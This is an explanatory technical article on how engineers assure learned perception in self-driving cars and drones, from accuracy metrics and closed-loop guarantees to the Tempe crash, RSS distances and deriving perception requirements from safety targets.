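# Assuring learned perception in self-driving cars and drones: accuracy tests and closed-loop guarantees

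## How perception steers a vehicle, and what a safety guarantee says

A self-driving car or autonomous drone must work out where it is and what is around it before it can decide how to move. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) supply raw data. Software called the perception module uses these data to estimate the vehicle's state or surroundings, such as its distance from the lane centre or the position of a pedestrian. The core of that module is usually a neural network, a program that learns its behaviour from examples rather than following rules written by an engineer.

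A controller then turns the estimate into steering, throttle and brake commands. Engineers know how to analyse controllers. But the MIT engineer Luca Carlone explains in Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* that the controller acts on perception results that nobody can guarantee to be correct. Assuring learned perception means producing evidence that the whole vehicle stays safe even though its perception is sometimes wrong, in a form that a regulator or an outside engineer can check.

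### Once round the loop

Lane keeping is the usual small example. *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues, 2021) works through it in full for a simulated electric car that uses a network called LaneNet to find lane markings in camera images. The symbols below follow *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025).

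| Symbol | Meaning | In the lane-keeping car |
|---|---|---|
| s | true state | position (x, y) of the middle of the front axle, and heading θ |
| e | environment | light, road surface, type of lane marking |
| o = g(s, e) | sensor data | a camera image |
| ŝ = h(o) | estimate | distance d to the lane centre, and angle ψ between car and lane |
| u = π(ŝ) | command | steering angle δ |
| s′ = f(s, u) | next state | position and heading one time step later |

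The ground truth is the actual value of the quantity the module estimates. On a straight lane along the x-axis, if y is the vehicle's position in metres to the left of centre, the true d is −y and the true ψ is −θ.

The controller in this example sets δ = ψ + arctan(K·d/v), up to the steering limit, where v is the speed and K is a constant that sets how sharply the car corrects. The car then moves according to y′ = y + v·sin(θ + δ)·Δt, with similar equations for x and θ. Suppose it travels at 5 m/s, parallel to the lane but 0.50 m left of centre, with K = 1 per second and a time step of 0.1 s. A correct estimate produces a steering angle of 5.7° to the right, and one step later the car is 0.45 m from the centre. If glare instead causes the network to place the car 0.20 m right of centre, the controller correctly applies its formula to the wrong estimate and steers 2.3° to the left, which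 moves the car out to 0.52 m from the centre.

A shift of seven centimetres in a tenth of a second is small, and with a good estimate at the next step the vehicle would correct it. But the next image is taken from the new position, so an error in one estimate changes the data used for the next. This cycle of estimate, action, movement and new data is the closed loop.

Light and weather enter the loop only through the sensor function g, which is a simplification because rain also makes roads slippery, an effect that would belong in f. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, ran an experiment that isolates this path. In a driving simulator, they combined three road shapes, six weather settings and three controllers into 54 scenarios in which a car had to stay in its lane and keep clear of the vehicle ahead. All 54 runs were safe when the controllers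 received the ground truth, but only the nine in clear weather were safe when they received estimates from neural networks. Because the other five weather settings were deliberately severe fog and rain, these results don't measure how often such a car would fail in ordinary use. They do show that perception alone can make a safe vehicle unsafe, even when no part is broken. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) places hazards of this sort, including missed detections, fog, shadows and sunlight, under "operational safety", which it separates from the hazards of malfunctioning equipment.

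### Scores for the network, tests for the vehicle

The least expensive way to examine a perception module is a component-level test. Engineers run the module alone on recorded images and score its output against the correct answers, which people have already marked.

In object detection, a reported box counts as a hit if it overlaps a marked box enough, often by at least half of the area that the two cover together. Suppose a set of images contains five pedestrians and a network reports four boxes, with confidence values of 0.95, 0.90, 0.70 and 0.60. The box at 0.70 surrounds a lamp post and the others are hits. Precision, the share of reports that are right, is 3/4 or 0.75. Recall, the share of real pedestrians that the network found, is 3/5 or 0.60. Average precision covers all confidence thresholds. It is the sum of the precision values at each hit, taken in order of confidence (1/1, 2/2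 and 3/4), divided by the number of pedestrians, which gives 0.55. Mean average precision is the mean of average precision over all object classes. If the same network scores 0.85 for cars, its mean over the two classes is 0.70. Benchmarks differ in how they smooth the calculation.

Quantities such as lane position need a different score, the mean absolute error, which is the average size of the errors. If a network misjudges the car's position by 0.02, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.70 m in four images, its mean absolute error is 0.20 m. The 0.70 m error is the one caused by glare in the example above.

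Component scores come from open-loop tests, in which the recording plays on regardless of what the software outputs. Engineers can also test a whole driving system this way, by comparing its planned steering with what a human driver did. In the lane-keeping example, the next recorded image would be the same after the good estimate as after the bad one. In a closed-loop test, the software's outputs move the vehicle in a simulator, on a test track or on a road, and engineers check whether the car leaves its lane.

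### Why the network has no specification

A proof of correctness cannot replace accuracy scores for a network that recognises people, because nobody can write down the precise property the network should satisfy. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) lists such a property among the requirements for a proof, along with a mathematical model of the system and a model of its environment.

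LaneNet takes images of 512 by 256 pixels, each with three colour values between 0 and 255, so the number of possible inputs has about 947,000 digits. Few of these inputs look like anything, and, as *CAMUS* (2019) notes, nobody can describe which ones do. A rule that identified pedestrians from pixels without error would already be the perfect detector the engineers wanted. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) considers defining a pedestrian by legs, torso, arms and head, but this does not help because each part is as hard to define in pixels as the pedestrian.

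This is a practical problem for the car industry because its functional-safety standard, ISO 26262, assumes that engineers specify every component fully and then verify it against the specification. A training set can't replace that specification because it is inevitably incomplete. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) therefore recommends relaxing this requirement for perception and adding partial checks, such as discarding any detected "pedestrian" more than nine feet tall. This check removes some false alarms but doesn't help when the network misses a pedestrian.

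Engineers can still specify the behaviour of the whole vehicle. Seshia and colleagues give the example of keeping a minimum distance from every object while moving, which doesn't mention any learned component. *VERIFAI* (2019), a testing toolkit, likewise evaluates perception by its effect on the complete system. Peper and colleagues give a sample requirement that a car make an emergency stop within five seconds whenever it observes a pedestrian in the road. Taken literally, a car that fails to observe the pedestrian complies without stopping. A sound requirement has to refer to the ground truth, so it should apply whenever a pedestrian is in the road.

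Engineers can also specify how large the error may be. Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems*, observe that it is unrealistic to define lane markings by pixel colour but easy to require that the estimated distance to the lane centre, ŝ, be within some r of the true distance, s, so that |ŝ − s| ≤ r. Checking this requires ground truth, which is free in a simulator, available at some expense from an instrumented test car, and unavailable in everyday driving. Tools that prove properties of neural networks cannot establish the condition, because it relates the estimate to the road and not to the image, so engineers have to test it on samples.

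### The operational design domain

A vehicle is expected to be safe only within its operational design domain, which the European Commission's 2022 text defines as the "operating conditions under which a given ADS is specifically designed to function" (ADS stands for automated driving system). Those conditions can include geography, weather, time of day and the type of road. Standardland's glossary entry *ODD* gives the example of a vehicle that drives only within a defined area, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph. In the notation above, the domain limits the environment e and some parts of the state s, such as speed.

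A manufacturer can define the domain from experience and then discover through analysis that it is too broad. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023), which studies an aircraft landing by camera and a drone flying through gates, identified a low sun as a condition that could compromise safety. Designers of such a system would have to improve the network or exclude the hours when the sun is low from the domain.

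Guidance from the University of York adds that the vehicle must detect when it has left its domain, then reach a safe state or hand control back to a driver. The vehicle can check some of the domain's limits with a clock and a map, but detecting that fog has become too thick for its particular network is much harder.

### Three forms of guarantee

A closed-loop guarantee begins with a set of unsafe states. For Hsieh and colleagues, these are the states where the middle of the car's axle is more than 2 m, half the lane width, from the lane's centre (|y| > 2 m). Half the car is therefore already over the line by the time it counts as unsafe. The guarantee covers every run that starts in a given set of states, here within 1.2 m of the centre and 15° of the lane's direction, and stays inside the operational design domain.

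Under a worst-case guarantee, the car never leaves the lane as long as every estimate stays within a given bound. Quanta Magazine gives the example of a poor speedometer. If the needle is never off by more than 5 mph, a driver who keeps it 5 mph below the limit never speeds. The proof uses the controller π and the motion f but not the inside of the network. The bound may be one number or may vary with the true state, in which case researchers call it a perception contract. Whether the network's estimates stay within the bound must be tested separately. Hsieh and colleagues sampled positions and lighting evenly and counted how many estimates fell inside the set that they had proved safe; under some conditions more than 90% did. If even one estimate in ten falls outside the bound, the worst-case guarantee no longer applies. Hsieh and colleagues also warn against treating the share of estimates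 inside the set as the probability that the car is safe, since positions and lighting are not evenly distributed on real roads.

The probabilistic form gives up "never": the car fails with probability at most β, with confidence 1 − α. Peper and colleagues write it as one probability inside another:

Pr over datasets [ Pr over runs (the run is safe) ≥ 1 − β ] ≥ 1 − α

The inner probability applies to driving runs, and the outer one to the random sample engineers used to measure the network's errors. With β = 0.01 and α = 0.05, at least 99 runs in 100 are safe, unless the dataset is among the 5% too unrepresentative for the bound to hold. To calculate the bound, the method counts how often each estimate occurred in each region of the state space, puts a confidence interval around each frequency, and finds the highest failure probability those intervals allow. The meaning of β depends on the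 length of a run. If the failure probability is 0.01 per minute and minutes are independent, the chance of at least one failure in an hour is 45%.

Statistical guarantees come from repeating the whole run and counting failures. If n independent runs produce none, then with confidence 1 − α the failure probability is at most 1 − α^(1/n). At 95% confidence, 300 runs without a failure support a bound of just under 1%, and a bound of one in a million takes about three million. This method doesn't require a mathematical model of the network, the controller or anything else, but the runs must be randomly sampled from the conditions of actual use.

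All of these statements depend on conditions, often the same ones. One is that the model of the vehicle is correct. Peper and colleagues assume that π and f are known exactly, and the equations of Hsieh and colleagues describe a car that does not skid, so their proof does not apply on ice. Runs on a real track avoid this condition because they use the car's actual motion, but runs in a simulator still depend on a model. Another condition is that the data are representative. Errors that engineers measured on dry summer roads are a poor guide to errors on roads covered in wet leaves.

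The guarantee also requires the environment to stay the same. Mitra and colleagues conclude that guarantees built on a fixed dataset hold only while the vehicle stays within a narrow operational design domain. For a vehicle that moves to a new place, Peper and colleagues add a third number, γ. They collect fresh data there and calculate a confidence of 1 − γ that the old model still fits. But their preferred overall figure is the median over all regions of the state space, so confidence may be lower than this in up to half of the regions. Retraining the network causes a similar problem even in the same place, because the errors were measured on the old network. Mitra and colleagues list transferring a proof from one version to the next among the open problems.

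## Why a good accuracy score does not show that the vehicle is safe

A component score is an average over recorded images. Recall, for example, is the same whether a network's misses are spread over a thousand pedestrians or all involve one pedestrian in consecutive images, but the consecutive misses are much more likely to keep the car from braking in time.

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s (45 mph) and can brake at 8 m/s². It needs 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 m to stop. If an obstacle becomes visible at 50 m, the car can travel for another 25 m, or 1.25 s, before it has to brake. At 10 frames a second, the camera supplies 12 frames in that time. Assume that one detection is enough and that the brakes act at once.

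The network has a recall of 90%, so it misses the obstacle in one frame out of ten. If the misses are independent, the network misses all 12 frames, and the vehicle crashes, in one approach out of a trillion (0.1¹²). If the network instead finds a given obstacle either in every frame or in none, the vehicle crashes in one approach out of ten, even though the recall is the same.

### Misses that persist

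Real detectors fall between these extremes. A Markov chain can describe them as moving between two states, "detected" and "missed", with fixed probabilities that depend only on the current state. In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020) set up simulator tests of this kind for Apollo, an open-source driving system. They varied the share of time an object went undetected separately from the average length of a miss, two quantities that recall does not distinguish.

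In the braking example, suppose the detector still misses 10% of frames, but each miss lasts five frames on average. A miss then continues into the next frame with probability 0.8, and the chance of missing all 12 frames is 0.1 × 0.8¹¹, or about 0.9%. If misses last ten frames on average, the chance is 3.1%.

Misses persist because consecutive frames look almost the same, and a network tends to repeat its mistake on a nearly identical input. Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, give an example from KITTI, a public set of recorded drives, in which a lidar detector lost a car for three frames, probably because the car was far away and its black surface absorbed the laser light. Detections normally pass to a tracker, software that links them from frame to frame and can keep a probability that each object exists. Suppose that probability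 starts at 99.9% and the detector misses 5% of the time. If the tracker's formula treats misses as independent, three in a row reduce the probability to 11%, and the tracker is close to deleting a car that is still there. If the formula allows misses to persist, the probability falls only to 87.5%. Assuming independence therefore causes errors in both the safety calculation and the vehicle's own software.

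Trackers can bridge only short gaps in detection. In a case from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), a car approaches a stopped vehicle, the tracker drops the vehicle after nine consecutive misses, and five more misses lead to a crash. An engineer would need to know how often 14 misses occur in a row, which neither recall nor average precision measures.

### Delay

An ordinary accuracy score also doesn't measure when an answer arrives. A car moving at 20 m/s travels 2 m during each tenth of a second of delay. Some of the delay is deliberate. Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) built driving software for their experiments in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, and its planner received an object only after the tracker had followed it for four consecutive frames. A rule like this filters out false alarms, but in the braking example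 it also means that the first detection must come by the ninth frame, not the twelfth.

If the car in the example starts to brake one second after the last safe moment, it has 5 m left and is still moving at 17.9 m/s (40 mph) when it hits the obstacle.

### The Tempe crash

Unstable perception and delay both played a part in a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. An Uber test vehicle, a modified Volvo SUV with an operator in the driver's seat, hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the events from the vehicle's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). According to the report, radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the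 SUV was travelling at 44 mph. The speeds in the report imply that the SUV was then about 110 m away from her.

The software predicted an object's path from its tracking history (its earlier positions) and a typical goal for its class. For example, a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would normally continue along that lane. Whenever an object's classification changed, the software discarded its tracking history. Objects classed as "other" had no goal, so the software treated them as stationary.

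| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle (radar) | none |
| 5.2 | other (lidar, as in all later rows) | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the left of the SUV |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternating between vehicle and other | alternating between stationary and left lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the left lane |
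| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the SUV's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the SUV's lane |

The pedestrian's successive positions showed that she was crossing the road, but the software repeatedly discarded them and started over. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had also programmed the system to suppress braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over, so that it would not react violently to false alarms. After that second, the system could no longer avoid a collision within its braking limits, and its design did not allow hard braking just to reduce the force of an impact. It sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The SUV was travelling at 39 mph just before it hit the pedestrian.

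The delay left the SUV too little room to stop. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 m/s², building up by no more than 5 m/s² each second, so a stop from 45 mph took about 42 m. The SUV was about 50 m from the pedestrian when the software first classified her as a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact, but only about 22 m away at 1.2 seconds.

The crash had causes besides perception failure. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone, and it listed Uber's weak safety procedures among the contributing factors. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history after a change of class. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes a replay in which Uber ran the sensor data through its September 2018 software. The new version classified the woman correctly when she was 88 m away, 4.5 seconds before the original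 time of impact, and would have begun braking more than 4 seconds before impact. That version contained other changes too, so the replay doesn't show how much keeping the history helped.

### Errors that matter and errors that don't

*Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that standard detection scores give every error the same weight. Missing a parked car behind the vehicle counts as much as missing one that is crossing its path. *EPSM* (2025) gives the example of a car that approaches an intersection while its detector misses one vehicle coming from the left on a collision course. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, stays between 0.76 and 0.93 over 28 frames as the gap closes. Safety-weighted scores are meant to correct this, and *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) compares one such score with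 collision rates in simulation.

Many other errors have no effect on what the vehicle does. In *Check Your Blind Spots*, Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) find where errors would affect it by inserting hypothetical objects into the planner's input and recording where an object would change the planned action. For a braking controller, this sensitive area is a corridor ahead of the car whose length depends on the car's speed and how hard it is already braking. Their method examines the whole scene at low resolution, then uses high resolution only in the sensitive area and around the detections that justify the current action.

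On three sets of recorded drives, this produced the same action as a full high-resolution detector on 97.5% to 98.7% of frames, using about a quarter of the pixels. A detector can apparently perform poorly over most of the image without much effect on braking. But the test compared its actions with the high-resolution detector's, not with the ground truth, so an obstacle that both versions missed counted as agreement.

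### How feedback absorbs some errors and magnifies others

In a closed loop, the vehicle can also correct the effects of earlier errors. For small angles, the lane-keeping car from the previous section follows y′ = 0.9y + 0.1ε, where y is its distance from the lane centre, y′ is that distance one step later, and ε is the error in the estimated distance. Two networks with the same mean absolute error of 0.20 m can affect this car differently. If the first network's error is +0.20 m or −0.20 m at random in each frame, most of the steering errors cancel, and the car wanders around the centre with a standard deviation of about 0.05 m. If the second network's error is always +0.20 m, the car settles 0.20 m to the left of centre. Longer errors also move the car further. The glare error that shifted the car by seven centimetres in one step would move a centred car by 0.67 m if it lasted three seconds.

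Feedback becomes harmful when an error takes the vehicle into a situation the test data do not cover. Recordings of good driving contain few images from a car that has drifted towards the kerb, so a network can score well on them and still fail to recover from its first mistake.

Codevilla, López and colleagues provided early evidence for this in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018). They trained 45 networks to turn camera images directly into steering angles in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and compared each network's error on recorded data with its success in completing routes in an unfamiliar town. The correlations given here ignore the sign, so 1 would mean that error predicted success perfectly and 0 that the two had no linear relation. With recordings from a single forward camera on a well-driven route, the correlation was only 0.39, even though the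 analysis covered just the better-scoring half of the networks. It rose to 0.54 when steering noise pushed the recording car off its line, and to 0.77 when the data included images from cameras pointing 30 degrees left and right, which resemble the view from a car that has gone off course.

Three networks with almost identical squared errors in the unfamiliar town, between 0.0065 and 0.0066, completed 4%, 36% and 56% of their trials. Codevilla and colleagues looked more closely at two networks with similar accuracy. One drove well, and the other crashed every time, usually because it turned at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction. The researchers had expected the sum of errors over successive frames to predict driving better, since a lasting bias is worse than random noise. It did not, so the persistence of errors alone does not explain why networks with similar accuracy drive so differently.

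### Planners that do not respond to what perception finds

A vehicle can perceive an obstacle correctly and still hit it, because the rest of the system may not act on what was perceived. Cercola, Luo and colleagues (October 2026), in *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, reported this failure in Alpamayo-1.5, a driving model that takes camera images and the car's recent motion, writes out its reasoning in words and generates a path. They built pairs of simulated scenes that differed only in whether a stationary obstacle stood in the lane. A simple classifier given the model's internal representation of the images could tell the two apart almost perfectly, scoring 0.998 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Yet 58.1% of the planned paths ran into the obstacle.

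A plan that looks bad at one moment might improve as the car gets closer, so the researchers also ran the model in a closed loop, in reconstructions of real drives. In 24 scenes, they made the vehicle ahead stop where the model could avoid it only by braking. The model slowed by about 2 m/s on average and still hit the stopped vehicle in 13 of the scenes. It hit none when the vehicle ahead kept moving. In a companion test with a stationary car placed 40 m ahead, the model had room to stop, since gentle braking of 0.35 to 1.4 m/s² would have been enough.

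The planned distance depended mainly on the car's current speed. Across 273 recorded real scenes, its correlation was 0.645 with current speed and 0.009 with the distance to the object ahead. The written reasoning also had little influence. When the researchers turned a stopped vehicle sideways across the lane, the share of reasoning texts that called for a stop rose from 10.4% to 99.0%, but the planned distance changed by only 0.41 m. The model could still brake. When the researchers constrained the path generator with the obstacle's exact position, without retraining the model, collisions in the 24 scenes fell from 13 to zero.

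Here, "perceives" means only that the information is present inside the model. The classifier's success proves this, but not that the model uses the information. All the hazards were synthetic, so the figures are not crash rates for real roads, but they do explain how a test on recorded data can miss the problem. Human drivers seldom approach a stationary obstacle at speed, so recordings contain few such moments. In the 273 real scenes, where no braking was necessary, only 2.5% of the model's paths touched the object. Where perception and planning are separate modules, engineers can look for this fault by giving the planner the ground truth, as Miao and colleagues did in their 54 runs.

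### How well scores predict driving

The most direct evidence on detectors is encouraging. Schreier and colleagues tested 16 lidar detectors in the same driving software, running each over 36 routes in CARLA. Average precision had a correlation of 0.903 with the number of collisions and 0.805 with the simulator's Driving Score, which multiplies the share of the route completed by penalties for collisions and traffic violations. The nuScenes Detection Score, which adds errors in position, size, direction and speed to average precision, had slightly higher correlations of 0.907 and 0.852. Giving nearby objects more weight in average precision raised its correlation with collisions to 0.955. Scoring a detector takes about four minutes, while the driving test takes three days, so there is a strong practical case for using these scores to discard weak detectors.

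The experiment has several limitations. With only 16 detectors, the correlation of 0.805 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.52 to 0.93, so the ranking of the scores is uncertain. Half of the detectors were versions that had completed only half their training, which widens the range of quality and tends to raise a correlation. All 16 fed the same planner, which received lane positions and traffic lights directly from the simulator. The researchers also calculated the scores on frames from each detector's own closed-loop drives, which include views that its errors led to and that a fixed benchmark would lack.

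Correlations are weaker for networks that go straight from sensor data to a planned path. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) repeated the 2018 comparison with 82 model variants on harder CARLA routes with more traffic. The two error measures that did best in 2018 had correlations of 0.22 and 0.56 with Driving Score. A new measure, which gives more weight to errors where the model is uncertain, reached 0.69. The uncertainty weighting also usually helped in tests on small real vehicles, including a converted radio-controlled car.

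*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, May 2026) compares two widely used benchmarks. Both score complete driving systems, not detectors, so the study does not directly show whether average precision predicts safety. NAVSIM is an open-loop test that checks a single four-second plan against recorded traffic. Bench2Drive is a closed-loop test on 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator. The paper collects published results for 15 methods, eight of which have complete scores on both benchmarks.

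| NAVSIM score | What it measures | Range over the eight systems | Rank correlation with Bench2Drive Driving Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ego progress | progress along the route | 78.7–91.3 | 0.83 |
| Drivable-area compliance | staying on the road | 91.9–99.0 | 0.71 |
| Time to collision | margin before a collision | 92.9–97.2 | 0.59 |
| No at-fault collision | avoiding collisions the car would cause | 97.8–99.5 | 0.45 |
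| Combined score | all of the above, and comfort | 83.4–93.5 | 0.90 |

An older measure, the average distance between the planned path and the human driver's path, was not significantly correlated with Driving Score among seven systems (−0.36, where a negative value means that smaller errors went with better driving).

With eight systems, a rank correlation must exceed about 0.74 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so only ego progress and the combined score pass. All eight systems scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on avoiding collisions. With so little variation, the low correlation for collisions does not show that avoiding them is unimportant.

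One system, SafeDrive, had the best results for collisions, road-keeping and time to collision but came only fifth in the closed loop. Wang and colleagues attribute this to overcautious driving, which Bench2Drive penalises, but their own data make that doubtful. SafeDrive had the third-highest progress score of the eight systems, above two that beat it in the closed loop, and the version of the Driving Score used for these figures reports slow driving separately. Wang and colleagues also suggest that small deviations compound. For example, a car that drives slightly too slowly misses a green light, waits through the red and eventually runs out of time. The study did not test this explanation.

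Together, these studies justify using recorded-data scores to rank similar candidates, provided that the test data include off-course views and the planner stays the same. They do not show what score is safe enough, because even a perfect correlation would be unchanged if every detector had twice as many collisions. Driving Score also reflects more than safety, since a car can lose points by failing to finish its route. And a few dozen simulated routes per system contain too few rare events to show whether the relationship still holds among vehicles that almost never crash.

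## Deriving what perception must achieve from the vehicle's safety requirement

To decide what score is good enough, engineers can work backwards from the crash they want to prevent. They calculate how late, how inaccurate and how intermittent perception can be before the controller can no longer avoid that crash. Many published analyses skip this step and assume that sensing is accurate. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (2025), a review of the assumptions behind guarantees for computer-controlled machines, found that explicit assumptions about perception appear less often with safety guarantees than with claims about feasibility or performance.

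### From a hazard to limits on perception

In the braking example, the hazard is that a car hits a stationary obstacle in its lane. If d is the gap to the obstacle and v is the car's speed, the unsafe states are those with d ≤ 0 while the car is still moving. The car must also avoid states from which it can't stop in time, such as travelling at 20 m/s with a gap of 20 m. The engineer therefore looks for the states from which the controller can still stop the car before the obstacle. With braking of 8 m/s², these are the states where d ≥ v²/(2 × 8), which means a gap of at least 25 m at 20 m/s. Engineers call this set invariant because a car that starts full braking inside it stays inside it, as the gap and the remaining stopping distance shrink by the same amount.

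Perception must trigger the controller before the car leaves the set. Suppose the controller brakes fully once a detection places the obstacle within 40 m, and the brakes take effect 0.3 s after the camera captures the image. The car travels 6 m in that time, so the true gap must be at least 31 m when the camera captures the image that triggers braking. The 9 m between this minimum and the 40 m threshold must cover all other errors.

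If perception can overestimate the gap by up to 3 m, the controller might not react until the true gap is 37 m, which leaves a margin of only 6 m. The car moves 2 m between frames, and the first frame may come almost 2 m after the 37 m point. The network can therefore miss at most two frames in a row. The full requirement is a range of 40 m, a delay of at most 0.3 s, an overestimate of at most 3 m and no more than two consecutive misses.

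An engineer can trade these limits against one another. If the controller reacts at 50 m instead, the car can tolerate seven consecutive misses. But the network must then detect objects 10 m further away, and every false alarm within 50 m causes hard braking, which is dangerous when another car is close behind.

### A safe distance from a moving vehicle

If the obstacle is another moving car, safety also depends on how its driver behaves. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, deal with this by stating what a careful driver may assume about others. They worked at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, and called their rules Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). The best-known rule gives the minimum distance between a rear car travelling at speed v_r and a front car travelling at v_f in the same direction:

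d_min = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max)

If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero. In the example below, both cars travel at 20 m/s, the response time ρ is 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 6 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s².

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| v_r·ρ | distance the rear car covers at its current speed before it responds | 10.00 m |
| ½·a·ρ² | extra distance if it accelerates at up to a during that time | 0.25 m |
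| (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2·b_min) | distance it then needs to stop, braking at b_min or harder | 36.75 m |
| v_f²/(2·b_max) | distance the front car covers if it brakes at b_max, the hardest braking the rule allows for | −25.00 m |
| d_min | | 22.00 m |

The proof works because the cars can't collide unless the gap first falls below d_min. From that moment, the rear car may accelerate by no more than a for the response time, and must then brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again. The formula ensures that it has enough room. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies this rule and a similar one for cars approaching each other head-on. Hasuo (2022) explains in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* that RSS is more a way to break safety down into conditions that engineers can check than a method of driving.

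If the front car brakes harder than b_max, the proof fails. Setting b_max extremely high would avoid this, but the rear car would then have to treat every car ahead as stationary and stay 47 m back in this example. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should choose the values.

The rule also shows how much each perception error matters. The response time includes the time perception needs to notice that the front car is braking, and doubling the response time to one second raises d_min to 36.3 m. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (2021) lists speed errors among those most relevant to RSS. If perception reports the front car's speed as 22 m/s instead of 20, the formula gives 16.75 m, which is 5.25 m too short. An engineer who adds a margin of 6 m to d_min can therefore allow for both a speed error of 2 m/s and a gap error of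 0.75 m.

Sideways errors need a separate limit. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a car travelling at 30 m/s with a stopped vehicle 150 m ahead. The car must immediately brake at 3 m/s² or more if the vehicle is in the car's lane, but does not need to brake hard if it is at the roadside. A position error of 5 m is only 3.3% of the distance, but it can lead the car to mistake one case for the other. The researchers therefore measure sideways position in lane widths.

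They also set a target of one accident from sensing mistakes per billion hours of driving, compared with roughly one fatal accident per million hours for human drivers. Testing one system against that target would take more than a billion hours of driving. To avoid this, they propose three separately engineered systems that vote on whether a situation is dangerous. Suppose each system misses a danger with probability at most p per hour and raises a false alarm with probability at most p. If any two systems make the same kind of mistake together at most c times as often as they would if their mistakes were independent, the combined failure probability is at most 6cp². With c = 1 and p = 10⁻⁵, the bound is 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, and each system needs on the order of 100,000 hours of test data.

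The weakest part of this argument is the assumption that c is small. If c is 100, the bound rises to 6 × 10⁻⁸ and misses the target. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that c should be small because different sensors fail in different ways. In bad weather, for example, a camera may miss objects while lidar reports objects that don't exist. But to measure c directly, engineers would have to observe two systems failing together, which would happen about once in ten billion hours if they failed independently. Checking the assumption this way would take at least as much driving as the voting scheme was meant to avoid.

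### How often perception may fail, and for how long

No test can show that a network will never exceed a given number of consecutive misses, so engineers also need an acceptable probability of exceeding it. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) derive one by dividing the permitted crash rate among hazards. For each hazard, they multiply three quantities: how often the situation occurs, how often perception makes a harmful sequence of errors in it, and how often that sequence leads to a crash.

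Suppose a manufacturer allows one crash with a stationary obstacle per 100 million hours, and the car approaches such an obstacle once every 100 hours. If every harmful sequence causes a crash, perception may fail in at most one approach in a million.

In the original braking example, the car crashes if the network misses all 12 frames. The network misses the first frame with probability 0.1, and each miss leads to another with probability q. Keeping the crash probability at or below 10⁻⁶ requires 0.1 × q¹¹ ≤ 10⁻⁶, so q must be below about 0.35. At that limit, a run of misses lasts only 1.5 frames on average. Raising recall from 90% to 99% relaxes the limit on q only to 0.43. If runs last five frames on average (q = 0.8), recall would have to be about 99.999%. Shortening runs of misses is therefore a much more practical way to meet the target here than making them rarer.

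Recall does not reveal q. To measure it, engineers need consecutive frames, and they count how often a miss follows a miss.

Even a correctly measured q can be misleading because it averages over easy and difficult objects. If one obstacle in 100,000 is impossible for the network to detect, the crash probability is at least ten times the target, yet the measured q hardly changes. Salay and colleagues therefore divide each situation by the conditions that affect perception. They consider it reasonable to treat position errors caused by rain as independent from frame to frame. But errors caused by the reflective surface of an oncoming car persist in every frame, and the calculation has to account for this.

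Each condition then has its own frame-by-frame score, which counts only errors that could contribute to a crash, such as missing a vehicle within 20 m while the car waits to turn left. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, the source of the previous section's example of 14 consecutive misses, applies this method and counts a miss as hazardous only inside a marked region of interest.

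Engineers can also write such limits in a formal language so that software can check them on recorded sequences. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022) gives the example of classifying an object correctly in at least four out of five frames. If this applies to every five consecutive frames, it rules out two errors in a row, which is much stricter than the 12-frame example requires.

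### Deriving the requirement automatically

The requirement can be calculated by hand for one obstacle and one braking manoeuvre. Mitra and colleagues note that for more complicated controllers, people may find it hard to write a requirement strong enough for safety but simple enough for existing verification tools.

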